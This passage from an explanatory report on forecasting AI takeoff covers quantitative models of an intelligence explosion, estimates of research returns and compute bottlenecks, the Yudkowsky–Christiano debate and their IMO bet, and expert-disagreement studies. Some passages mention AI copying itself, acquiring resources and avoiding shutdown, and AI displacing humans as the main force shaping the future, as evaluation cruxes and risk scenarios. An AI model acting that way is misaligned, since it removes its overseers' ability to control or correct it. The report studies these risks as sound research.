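The team published a detailed map, but its numerical work was at a much earlier stage. The summary report describes the software as an initial implementation that can incorporate probabilities. In the takeoff module, the chance of a jump depends partly on how many breakthroughs remain, and the team hadn't settled what counts as a breakthrough. The provisional ranges were up to nine for "few" and 10 to 100 for "intermediate".

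The third condition on the path above was a single node, even though the whole dispute about bottlenecks belongs there. This left one of the parts of the map that people most needed as the least developed. The team recognised that people disagree strongly about which physical processes would hold AI back, and that the node probably needed more detail.

Ability was also hard to measure, because steady progress on a test can accompany a large jump in what a model can do. A larger language model might score 99.9% where a smaller one scored 99%, yet be able to plan a year ahead and run a company when the smaller one can plan only a day ahead. The team treated intelligence, ability and economic usefulness as roughly the same thing, while admitting that they aren't.

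The team also wanted probabilities from experts, but only after checking that the experts understood the questions the same way. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes an exercise in which experts group cards labelled with AI safety terms and explain their choices. The team had tested its methods internally but not yet used them with outside experts. It also suspected that the map might be more valuable than the estimates.

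### Using a language model to draw the network

Building such a network by hand can take weeks. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to build one in minutes. A language model first identifies which claims in a text influence which others. It then looks for the probabilities the network needs, turning phrases such as "very likely" into numbers such as 0.85. Meyer separated the two stages after an early version produced a different structure on each run and probabilities with no visible connection to the text.

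One sample output gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe overall, 65% if AI systems seek power and 0.1% if they don't. These numbers imply about a 15% chance that AI systems seek power, since (0.10 − 0.001) / (0.65 − 0.001) = 0.15. A reader who thinks 15% is much too low or too high has found a disagreement they might never have noticed in the original prose.

*The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to Meyer's thesis, reports that the system's networks scored about 0.75 to 0.80 on well-structured arguments, using a measure that reaches 1 only if the system finds everything it should and adds nothing wrong. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts, where much of the takeoff dispute took place. The system's probabilities were within 0.15 of experts' estimates in 70% of cases.

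Some of these errors may come from texts that have no single correct reading. When two people worked on the same texts independently, they agreed on about 85% of the main causal links, but their probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.6. The accuracy figures are also weak evidence, because the appendix doesn't give the number of texts or experts behind them. Elsewhere in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer leaves comprehensive validation to future work.

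A more basic limitation for takeoff is that the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a circle, while an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop. MTAIR and AMTAIR both fit the loop into a network by making the explosion a node of its own, but working out what happens inside that node takes an equation.

### The feedback loop as an equation

Let R be the total amount of AI research ever done, measured so that R is 1 at the start, and let the quality of AI software be R^r. The exponent r measures how much software improves as research accumulates. When total research doubles, software gets 1.7 times as good if r is 0.8, twice as good if r is 1, and 2.3 times as good if r is 1.2.

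Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research per day. The rate at which research accumulates is therefore proportional to R^r, and with a suitable unit of time it equals R^r:

dR/dt = R^r

One unit of time is how long it would take, at the starting pace, to do as much research as people and machines have ever done. Dividing both sides by R^r and integrating gives, for any r other than 1:

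R^(1−r) = 1 + (1 − r)t

The result depends on which side of 1 the exponent is:

- If r = 0.8, R = (1 + 0.2t)^5. Research keeps growing, but its percentage growth slows down.
- If r = 1, R = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If r = 1.2, R = 1 / (1 − 0.2t)^5, which becomes infinite at time 5.

When r is 1.2, the first doubling of research takes about 0.65 units of time and each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 5 units. The 45-month limit in *AI 2027*'s timelines model arose in the same way. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

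Research gets harder in all three cases. If the pace of research stayed constant, as it might with a fixed human staff, software's percentage growth rate would fall steadily even if r were 1.2. Thorstad's evidence of diminishing returns therefore counts against an explosion only if it shows that r is below 1.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before time 5. We can still use it to work out whether progress would speed up until something outside the equation limited it.

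### When chips or experiments set the pace

The equation assumes that more AI researchers always produce proportionally more research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many there might be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. A model generates about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If AI matched expert researchers and needed the same computing power to run as today's models, those chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million people. With a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

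Those millions of AI researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than the company had before. They might also have to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more. Two simple changes to the equation represent these limits. The first caps research at ten times its starting pace because of a shortage of chips for experiments. The second lets the company switch to better AI researchers only once per unit of time. The table shows the total research done, R, under each assumption.

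| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 4 | Time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 19 | 32 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 148 |
| r = 1.2 | 3.1 | 13 | 3,125 | Infinite |
| r = 1.2, pace limited to ten times the start | 3.1 | 11 | 31 | 41 |
| r = 1.2, one upgrade per unit of time | 2.0 | 4.3 | 26 | 76 |

The shortage of chips makes the explosion short-lived. Research is fastest at about time 1.6, after which software's percentage growth rate falls, reaching about a quarter of its starting value by time 5. Waiting for upgrades has a milder effect. Growth still accelerates, and by time 8 this case has overtaken unrestricted exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity. Ord's work on the time needed for each round of the feedback loop leads to the same conclusion.

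Companies may get around both limits. Chan and colleagues point out that engineers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and that better methods may let researchers learn more from small experiments. It's unclear how far either approach can go.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a much larger model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His takeoff therefore ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson guessed that going from full automation to superintelligence would take less than a year.

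Davidson treated takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. He measured the distance in "effective compute", which counts a doubling of software efficiency as a doubling of chips. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. Biology and machine learning provided only weak evidence, and he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

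The speed of takeoff in Davidson's model depends on how quickly software improves, how quickly chips get cheaper, and how quickly companies increase spending on training. In a simple version without help from AI, effective compute grew by about half an order of magnitude per year, so takeoff lasted eight years. A more careful treatment of investment raised this to 12 years. When Davidson let AI speed up research and economic growth, takeoff shortened to five years. He then ran the model many times with different inputs, and the median takeoff lasted about three years.

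| Chance that takeoff is over within this time | Model | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own estimates have a wider range than the model's because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden jump, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it. The model also leaves out shortages of data. Its most debatable assumption is that enough computing power would have produced human-level AI even with the algorithms of 2020. Someone who thinks AI still needs a fundamentally new idea can't express that view by changing the inputs.

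At least one input now looks out of date. Davidson wrote that software was doubling in efficiency about once a year, while Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate of 4.5 months for training. Better software alone would take about 13 years to cover four orders of magnitude at the older rate, but five at the newer one. Using the newer rate would bring forward Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, which was 2043.

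### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several published estimates and adds a new one, mainly about the cost of running language models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
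| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The estimates may also share errors. Companies were rapidly adding chips during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have needed the extra chips. In that case, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r. The amount of research is also uncertain, since one set of estimates measures it by counting the people who published papers.

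Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would be under the more optimistic figures. In their equation, the exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up as research effort grows, and the exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Averaging estimates from three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent r, which is λ divided by β, is about 1.4. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

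Under the same equation, software becomes infinitely good about two months later, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. The value of λ is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect less than a doubling, since people duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. Two people can therefore agree about r, and so about whether progress accelerates, but disagree about how fast.

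Tadepalli objects to describing software with a single number, because the usual equation implies that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and improving capability alone forces the company to spread the same chips over more tasks.

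The number of people working at leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and efficiency about 2.5-fold. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of headcount growth (0.92 / 0.86) gives 1.07, barely above the threshold. The equivalent figure for capability, 3.45, relies on METR's measurements of task length and on the assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it.

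Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from plausible ranges, and 49% of the runs produced an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli points out that this figure depends on the ranges chosen, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out possible shortages of chips for training or experiments, the most common objection from people who expect bottlenecks.

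### Can researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that bottleneck. They asked whether researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by putting more thought into choosing and designing them. If so, a company with millions of AI researchers could keep speeding up on the same chips. Otherwise, research has a maximum pace, as in the table above, and an explosion would be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could set one off without AI.

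Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more extra computing power per employee a company buys in response to such a change, the better computing power seems to substitute for researchers. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in computing power per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. A value above 1 allows an intelligence explosion, while a value below 1 makes one very unlikely.

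Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which favours an explosion. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, and those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. When they accounted for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

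Neither figure deserves much confidence. Both are based on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Still, the study shows that people need to find out whether small experiments reliably predict what works in the largest models.

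### Five steps at 80%

A model that splits a claim into steps has to put them back together. Suppose an argument for an intelligence explosion has five steps and a forecaster gives each one 80%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

This is the probability of an explosion only if each 80% is conditional on all the earlier steps and no other route leads to an explosion. Forecasters can easily get either part wrong.

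As with the assumptions behind *AI 2027*, the steps are unlikely to be independent. If the first step has a probability of 80% and each later step has a probability of 95% once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is 65%, about twice the 33% for five independent steps at 80% each. Someone who considered each step separately could still reasonably give each one 80%. Dependence can also lower the answer. For example, a company with millions of AI researchers is more likely to run short of chips for experiments than one with a few thousand people.

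The product of the five steps' probabilities is too low because an explosion could also happen by other routes. In MTAIR's second path, AI designs better chips, which run more copies of the AI, and those copies design still better chips. If other routes have a 30% chance of producing an explosion when the five-step route fails, the total probability rises from 33% to 53%. The team also noted that software and hardware might produce an explosion together even if neither could alone, a possibility its model left out.

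Engineers have multiplied probabilities like this for decades. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the risk of a nuclear disaster by splitting it into smaller failures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the method works well when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Their paper is about harm from AI, but nobody has a complete list of the routes to an intelligence explosion either.

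A Bayesian network can represent the dependence between steps, but it needs many more numbers. A node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight conditional probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues warn that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts. Small errors also build up. AMTAIR's probabilities were within 0.15 of experts' estimates in 70% of cases. If the probability for each of the five steps were 0.15 too low, the result would be 12% instead of 33%, and if each were 0.15 too high, it would be 77%.

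A critic asked, about a model of AI risk, whether it would be better to ask experts directly for the final probability. Krys, a co-author of the paper by Jackson and colleagues, replied that in his team's experience, experts give better estimates when the model is more detailed. He treated it as a separate question whether those estimates can be combined reliably. The tribe experiment gives reason to take that second question seriously, because the analysts who used ACH were good at judging individual clues but no better than the others at reaching the answer.

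### Which input drives the answer?

In *Discussion*, a chapter of the AMTAIR thesis, Meyer responds to the objection that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. Experts who call something "highly likely" are already using rough probabilities, and writing them down lets other people challenge them. Changing the numbers also shows which ones matter. Often it's enough to know whether a probability is closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

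Tadepalli found that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The growth of task length, which has received much attention, made almost no difference. Someone with a limited budget for takeoff research could reasonably spend it on measuring how fast the cost of running AI is falling.

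That advice is only as reliable as the model behind it. Task length matters little in Tadepalli's model, partly because Tadepalli gave its growth a narrow range and partly because capability seldom limited progress. A shortage of chips for experiments has no effect because it isn't an input. Whitfill and Wu reached opposite conclusions from nearly the same data by changing how experiments enter the equation. A modeller who chose one version and varied only its inputs could easily miss that disagreement.

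## Does structured debate bring the disputants closer?

In a debate, an opponent can quickly spot an assumption that a modeller working alone could easily miss. People who disagree about AI have tried debate in several forms, from a late-night chat to a two-month project with forecasters. They mostly came away with a better understanding of why they disagreed, but moved hardly any closer to agreement.

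### Two theories that agree until the end

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff for two hours in an online chat. Yudkowsky had just written a long, exasperated commentary on Christiano's essay, which defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output.

Christiano expected AI to become more useful in each field by small steps. Poor coding assistants would come first, then slightly better ones, and they would speed up programming a great deal before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. At some point AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He also expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars by then, and a field that crowded would leave few large discoveries for one project to stumble on. He thought that if some system could improve itself explosively within a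 day, an earlier one could have done it within a month, so the explosion would have started with the earlier system.

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay close to its usual trend until AI suddenly killed everyone. One reason was that regulation and bureaucracy would keep useful AI out of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if getting permission to sell it takes years. His other reason was that feedback loops have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows if it leads to 1.001. A slightly worse pile did come before the first one that worked, but perhaps by only an hour.

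Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans build spaceships and chimpanzees can't build them at all. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would be unlikely to miss such a large gain for long. Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its revenue would jump when it finally hired salespeople, but few companies make that mistake.

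They learned little from any of this about the following five years. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected much the same until the disaster. Ordinary evidence would separate the two theories slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the gradual theory gives a 90% chance of smooth progress next year and the sudden theory gives 80%. A smooth year is then only 1.125 times as probable under the gradual theory as under the sudden one, and it would take six in a row to double the odds in favour of the gradual theory. One year with a sharp jump, which is twice as probable under the sudden theory (20% against 10%), would cancel all six.

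### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted a bet on record because Yudkowsky kept saying that events had caught gradualists by surprise. Christiano argued that anyone who claims this has to say beforehand what they expect. The two considered several questions but couldn't settle on one that night.

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model | Quickly reaches some level below $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | Could stagnate for five years or leap within two | Yudkowsky's theory allowed almost any result |
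| World output grows 10% in a single year before the end | Very likely | Hard to achieve because of regulation | Yudkowsky could only win once the world had ended |
| Trillions of dollars of investment in AI research | Expected | Nearly ruled out | Yudkowsky hoped for something that would happen sooner |
| Nvidia's shares fall behind those of other AI companies | Expected | No view | They had nothing to disagree about |

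The Codex question came closest to producing a bet. Yudkowsky offered to consider betting on "literally anything else" against Christiano's smooth rise in the product's income. But neither would have been surprised if the product failed, and Yudkowsky worried that competition could keep its income far below its value to programmers.

Christiano's prediction about Nvidia was wrong. Its shares rose several-fold over the next few years and outperformed most of the industry. The result provides almost no evidence about takeoff, which is a common problem with predictions that are easy to check.

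Before the conversation, Christiano had assumed that if one project could come from nowhere with an AI that could end the world, another should be able to come from nowhere with a hugely profitable product. He learned that Yudkowsky expected the first without the second, because bureaucracy would stop the product but not a hostile superintelligence. This helped him understand Yudkowsky's view, but it also removed the easiest questions to bet on, since money was their only general measure of impact.

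Yudkowsky's theory ruled out little, but it wasn't necessarily empty. He had said that his confident predictions were about what happens after AI passes a certain level, and a theory can be right about that without predicting software sales. Christiano's answer seems fair too. He was willing to accept that their disagreement had no early consequences, but then Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that early events had proved him right. Yudkowsky didn't entirely stop making such claims. In a later exchange with Christiano, he called one new result an iota of evidence for Christiano. Two weeks afterwards he wrote that another, a program called EfficientZero that reportedly learned Atari games, would if true falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Neither of them had named such a program as a test during the September chat.

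### A gold medal in mathematics

In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a bet they could make about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians get six problems over two days. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

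Yudkowsky's probability that an AI would win was twice Christiano's (0.16 / 0.08), while Christiano's probability that none would was 1.1 times Yudkowsky's (0.92 / 0.84). Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain more credit, but only if an AI won, which both thought unlikely.

Christiano also wrote down how losing would change his mind. His probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30% to 50%. To be consistent, he would then have to lower it slightly if no AI won:

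(0.30 − 0.08 × 0.50) / 0.92 = 0.28

So he thought there was a 92% chance that he would learn almost nothing and an 8% chance that he would learn a good deal. Although he was the leading gradualist in public, he started out thinking there was a 30% chance that his opponent was right about the main question.

Yudkowsky won. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Christiano discussed some confusion about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The result met either deadline, and he confirmed that he had lost.

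The win was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. With one more problem of middling difficulty, the models might have missed gold without being any less capable. Christiano had foreseen this, raising his estimate for gold to 8% because four contests gave AI four chances of an easy year. He gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which both models failed to solve.

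The medal's bearing on takeoff is less clear. Christiano had warned that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had attracted little money, so a sudden success there wouldn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He thought a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradually scaling up models. But two of the richest AI developers won the medals at the same time, with language models and almost identical results. That looks more like progress in a crowded field than like one project pulling ahead with a secret. Yudkowsky earned the credit they had agreed on, but a gradualist could still reasonably count how the medals were won as evidence for gradualism. One reader commented afterwards that they had lost track of which underlying disagreement the bet was meant to test.

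The 2021 debate seems to have moved its audience more than its participants. Alexander reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered their probability of Christiano's slow takeoff by about 4%, to 69%. In a small survey that scored opinions from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7. The people who answer such surveys are probably unusual, and their shift doesn't show that they became more accurate. Alexander himself thought Christiano made the stronger argument about chimpanzees.

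### Two months with the other side

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people did this for eight weeks. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 specialists who thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptical group consisted of two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions about world events.

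Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant about 31. Their main job was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
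| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at the thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap in the first forecast narrowed by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues don't count this as a real convergence, since many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. The study also had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without the debate, so even a bigger change would have been hard to interpret.

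One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments about dangerous AI unconvincing, but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without such a demonstration. On average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty.

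That is a small result for two months' work, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 20% and would go to 30% if the evaluator found the dangerous abilities, and to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic starts at 0.12% and would go to 0.5% after a positive finding. That finding would make the sceptic's estimate about four times as high, but the gap would widen from about 20 points to 29.5, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise by more points in response to the same evidence. In this example, the gap would narrow only if the evaluator found nothing.

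The questions that mattered most to one group tended not to matter to the other. Concerned participants cared about whether researchers were learning to align AI with human intentions, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Research that answered one group's biggest question therefore might not change the other group's views.

The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement doesn't come from a lack of information or from not having heard the other view, because the two sides had so much exposure to both that they would otherwise have moved further. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise found moderate evidence against the idea that the participants had failed to engage with or understand each other.

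The last three rows of the table are the most useful for the takeoff dispute. The groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but their estimates of when AI would take over as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Some sceptics argued that physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would continue to need people. This is close to the persistent-bottleneck position, although the question was about power in the world, not just AI's abilities. The two groups' estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were nearly the same, which suggests that they disagreed largely about how fast things would happen, even though the dispute had seemed to be about whether AI is dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) opens with this result,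 that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

The project involved only 22 people, so its results are limited evidence. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. A different group of 11 specialists might have started much closer to the sceptics.

### A tournament and a panel

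The collaboration followed a larger attempt with a similar result. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone, then in teams, and then after reading other teams' arguments. The organisers offered money for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. Karger and colleagues reported in a 2025 journal article that few people changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

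By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI. On the olympiad question, the typical superforecaster had expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of a win by 2025 and experts 8.6%, which is close to Christiano's figure. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

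The experts forecast AI progress better than the people known for their forecasting records, though neither group did well. This is only weak evidence that the experts are also right about extinction, because participants who forecast the short-term questions more accurately weren't consistently more or less worried about the long term. Someone could correctly predict that AI will learn mathematics quickly but still misjudge what it will do afterwards.

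The institute has since set up a standing panel of more than 300 experts, whom it surveys repeatedly and who don't have to persuade anyone. In results published in November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by the end of 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A "slow" scenario, in which AI is a helpful assistant but transforms little, got 28%, and a scenario in between got the rest. A critic objected that respondents had no way to reject all three. This is the same missing-column problem as in ACH, and it would matter most to someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes.

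These answers also came before AI's mathematical results of 2026. A panel can show how such results affect experts' forecasts because the institute can ask the same people the same question again, whereas debates usually end before new evidence arrives.

### Extracting the disagreement from podcasts

Rosenberg and colleagues needed their disputants to take part for two months, whereas the system in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), called PEEL, uses language models to find the reasoning in what people have already said. Like AMTAIR, PEEL turns text into a structure of linked claims, but it labels the claims by type and assigns no probabilities.

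The material came from almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews researchers, company founders and other public figures for two or three hours at a time. The episodes ran from April 2018 to March 2026. The procedure had four main steps:

1. The models summarised what each guest said about the effects and risks of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
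2. They broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises that the guest had left unstated. Each premise was a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.
3. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different person, and asked whether one speaker could hold both.
4. If not, they looked for the premises that conflicted and separated the "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved.

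Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. They found 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

To check the second step, two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' output. Both accepted 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, and neither found any invented content. An earlier version did worse, leaving at least one student only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains.

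On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. If every kind of premise were equally likely to cause trouble, each kind's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises. The shares turned out quite different:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
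| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Forecasts caused more than twice their share of the disagreement, and facts caused about half of theirs. Chance would not easily explain these differences, even after accounting for each conclusion appearing in many pairs.

The method's results vary by topic. On AI's effect on jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. On AI companions, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, and values and definitions seemed to matter more, though that sample was small.

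One of the published examples is about takeoff. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, said that the worst risks from AI are overstated and manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said that controlling superintelligence permanently is impossible. PEEL found seven disagreements between them, three of them roots. The first root was whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of the other disagreements depended on it. The other two roots were about whether people could recover from a failure.

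That is one pair, chosen as an illustration. PEEL covers AI risk in general, and the percentages don't show how many of the root disagreements are about pace. Others are about whether AI would have harmful goals or whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, and two people who agreed about the length of takeoff could still disagree about those questions.

The human check was also limited to the extraction of arguments from summaries that the models had written. The percentages depend on later steps, in which the models identify which premises conflict and classify each conflict. For those steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other, but they could agree and still be wrong. The types can also be hard to tell apart. The models labelled Yampolskiy's statement that existential risks allow no second chance as a fact, but it could also be read as a definition,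 since an existential catastrophe is by definition one that people don't recover from. Reclassifying many such claims would change the table.

Values might be under-represented too, because people often leave them unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models also recovered unstated premises, which made up over 40% of the value judgements they found. They also point to the adversarial collaboration, where participants had two months to raise differences in values and still disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The best reason to believe either result is that two such different methods gave similar answers.

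Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that people can update forecasts as evidence accumulates and narrow causal disagreements through research, whereas disagreements over values need negotiation. That is right in principle, but a disagreement about 2100 can be factual even if no evidence available this decade can settle it. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much evidence arriving by 2030 would help, and the answer to one of their best questions would close only a twentieth of the gap.

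A root in PEEL's sense isn't necessarily a crux either. The models judged that four of LeCun and Yampolskiy's other disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed about the pace of progress. But nobody asked LeCun, who might have found another reason for his conclusion.

### Is agreement the right measure?

These debates mostly failed to bring the disputants closer. Yudkowsky and Christiano kept their theories after their chat, the tournament changed few minds, and the collaboration left its two groups more than a hundredfold apart. The debates were better at finding the source of a disagreement. Christiano learned why Yudkowsky expected no warning from the economy, the collaboration revealed the 405-year difference over timing, and PEEL sorted seven tangled disagreements into three.

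Agreement isn't always an improvement, however. In the 2022 tournament, the experts put the chance of an AI winning the olympiad at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. An AI did win, so the experts' forecast would have been worse if they had deferred to the superforecasters or met them halfway, at about 5%. Averaging removed some of the analysts' errors in the tribe experiment because those errors partly cancelled out, but both groups' estimates in the tournament were too low. People under pressure to agree may also drop an unusual view that is correct, and it would have been a loss if Christiano and Yudkowsky had settled on a compromise that neither had reason to believe.

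A better test might be whether each side can describe the other's position in terms the other accepts. Yudkowsky admitted in his commentary that he couldn't do this for one of Christiano's arguments, and during the chat Christiano couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky misunderstood him or was just being annoying. The participants in the longer collaboration seem to have done better. This test is also limited, because both sides can be wrong even if they understand each other perfectly.

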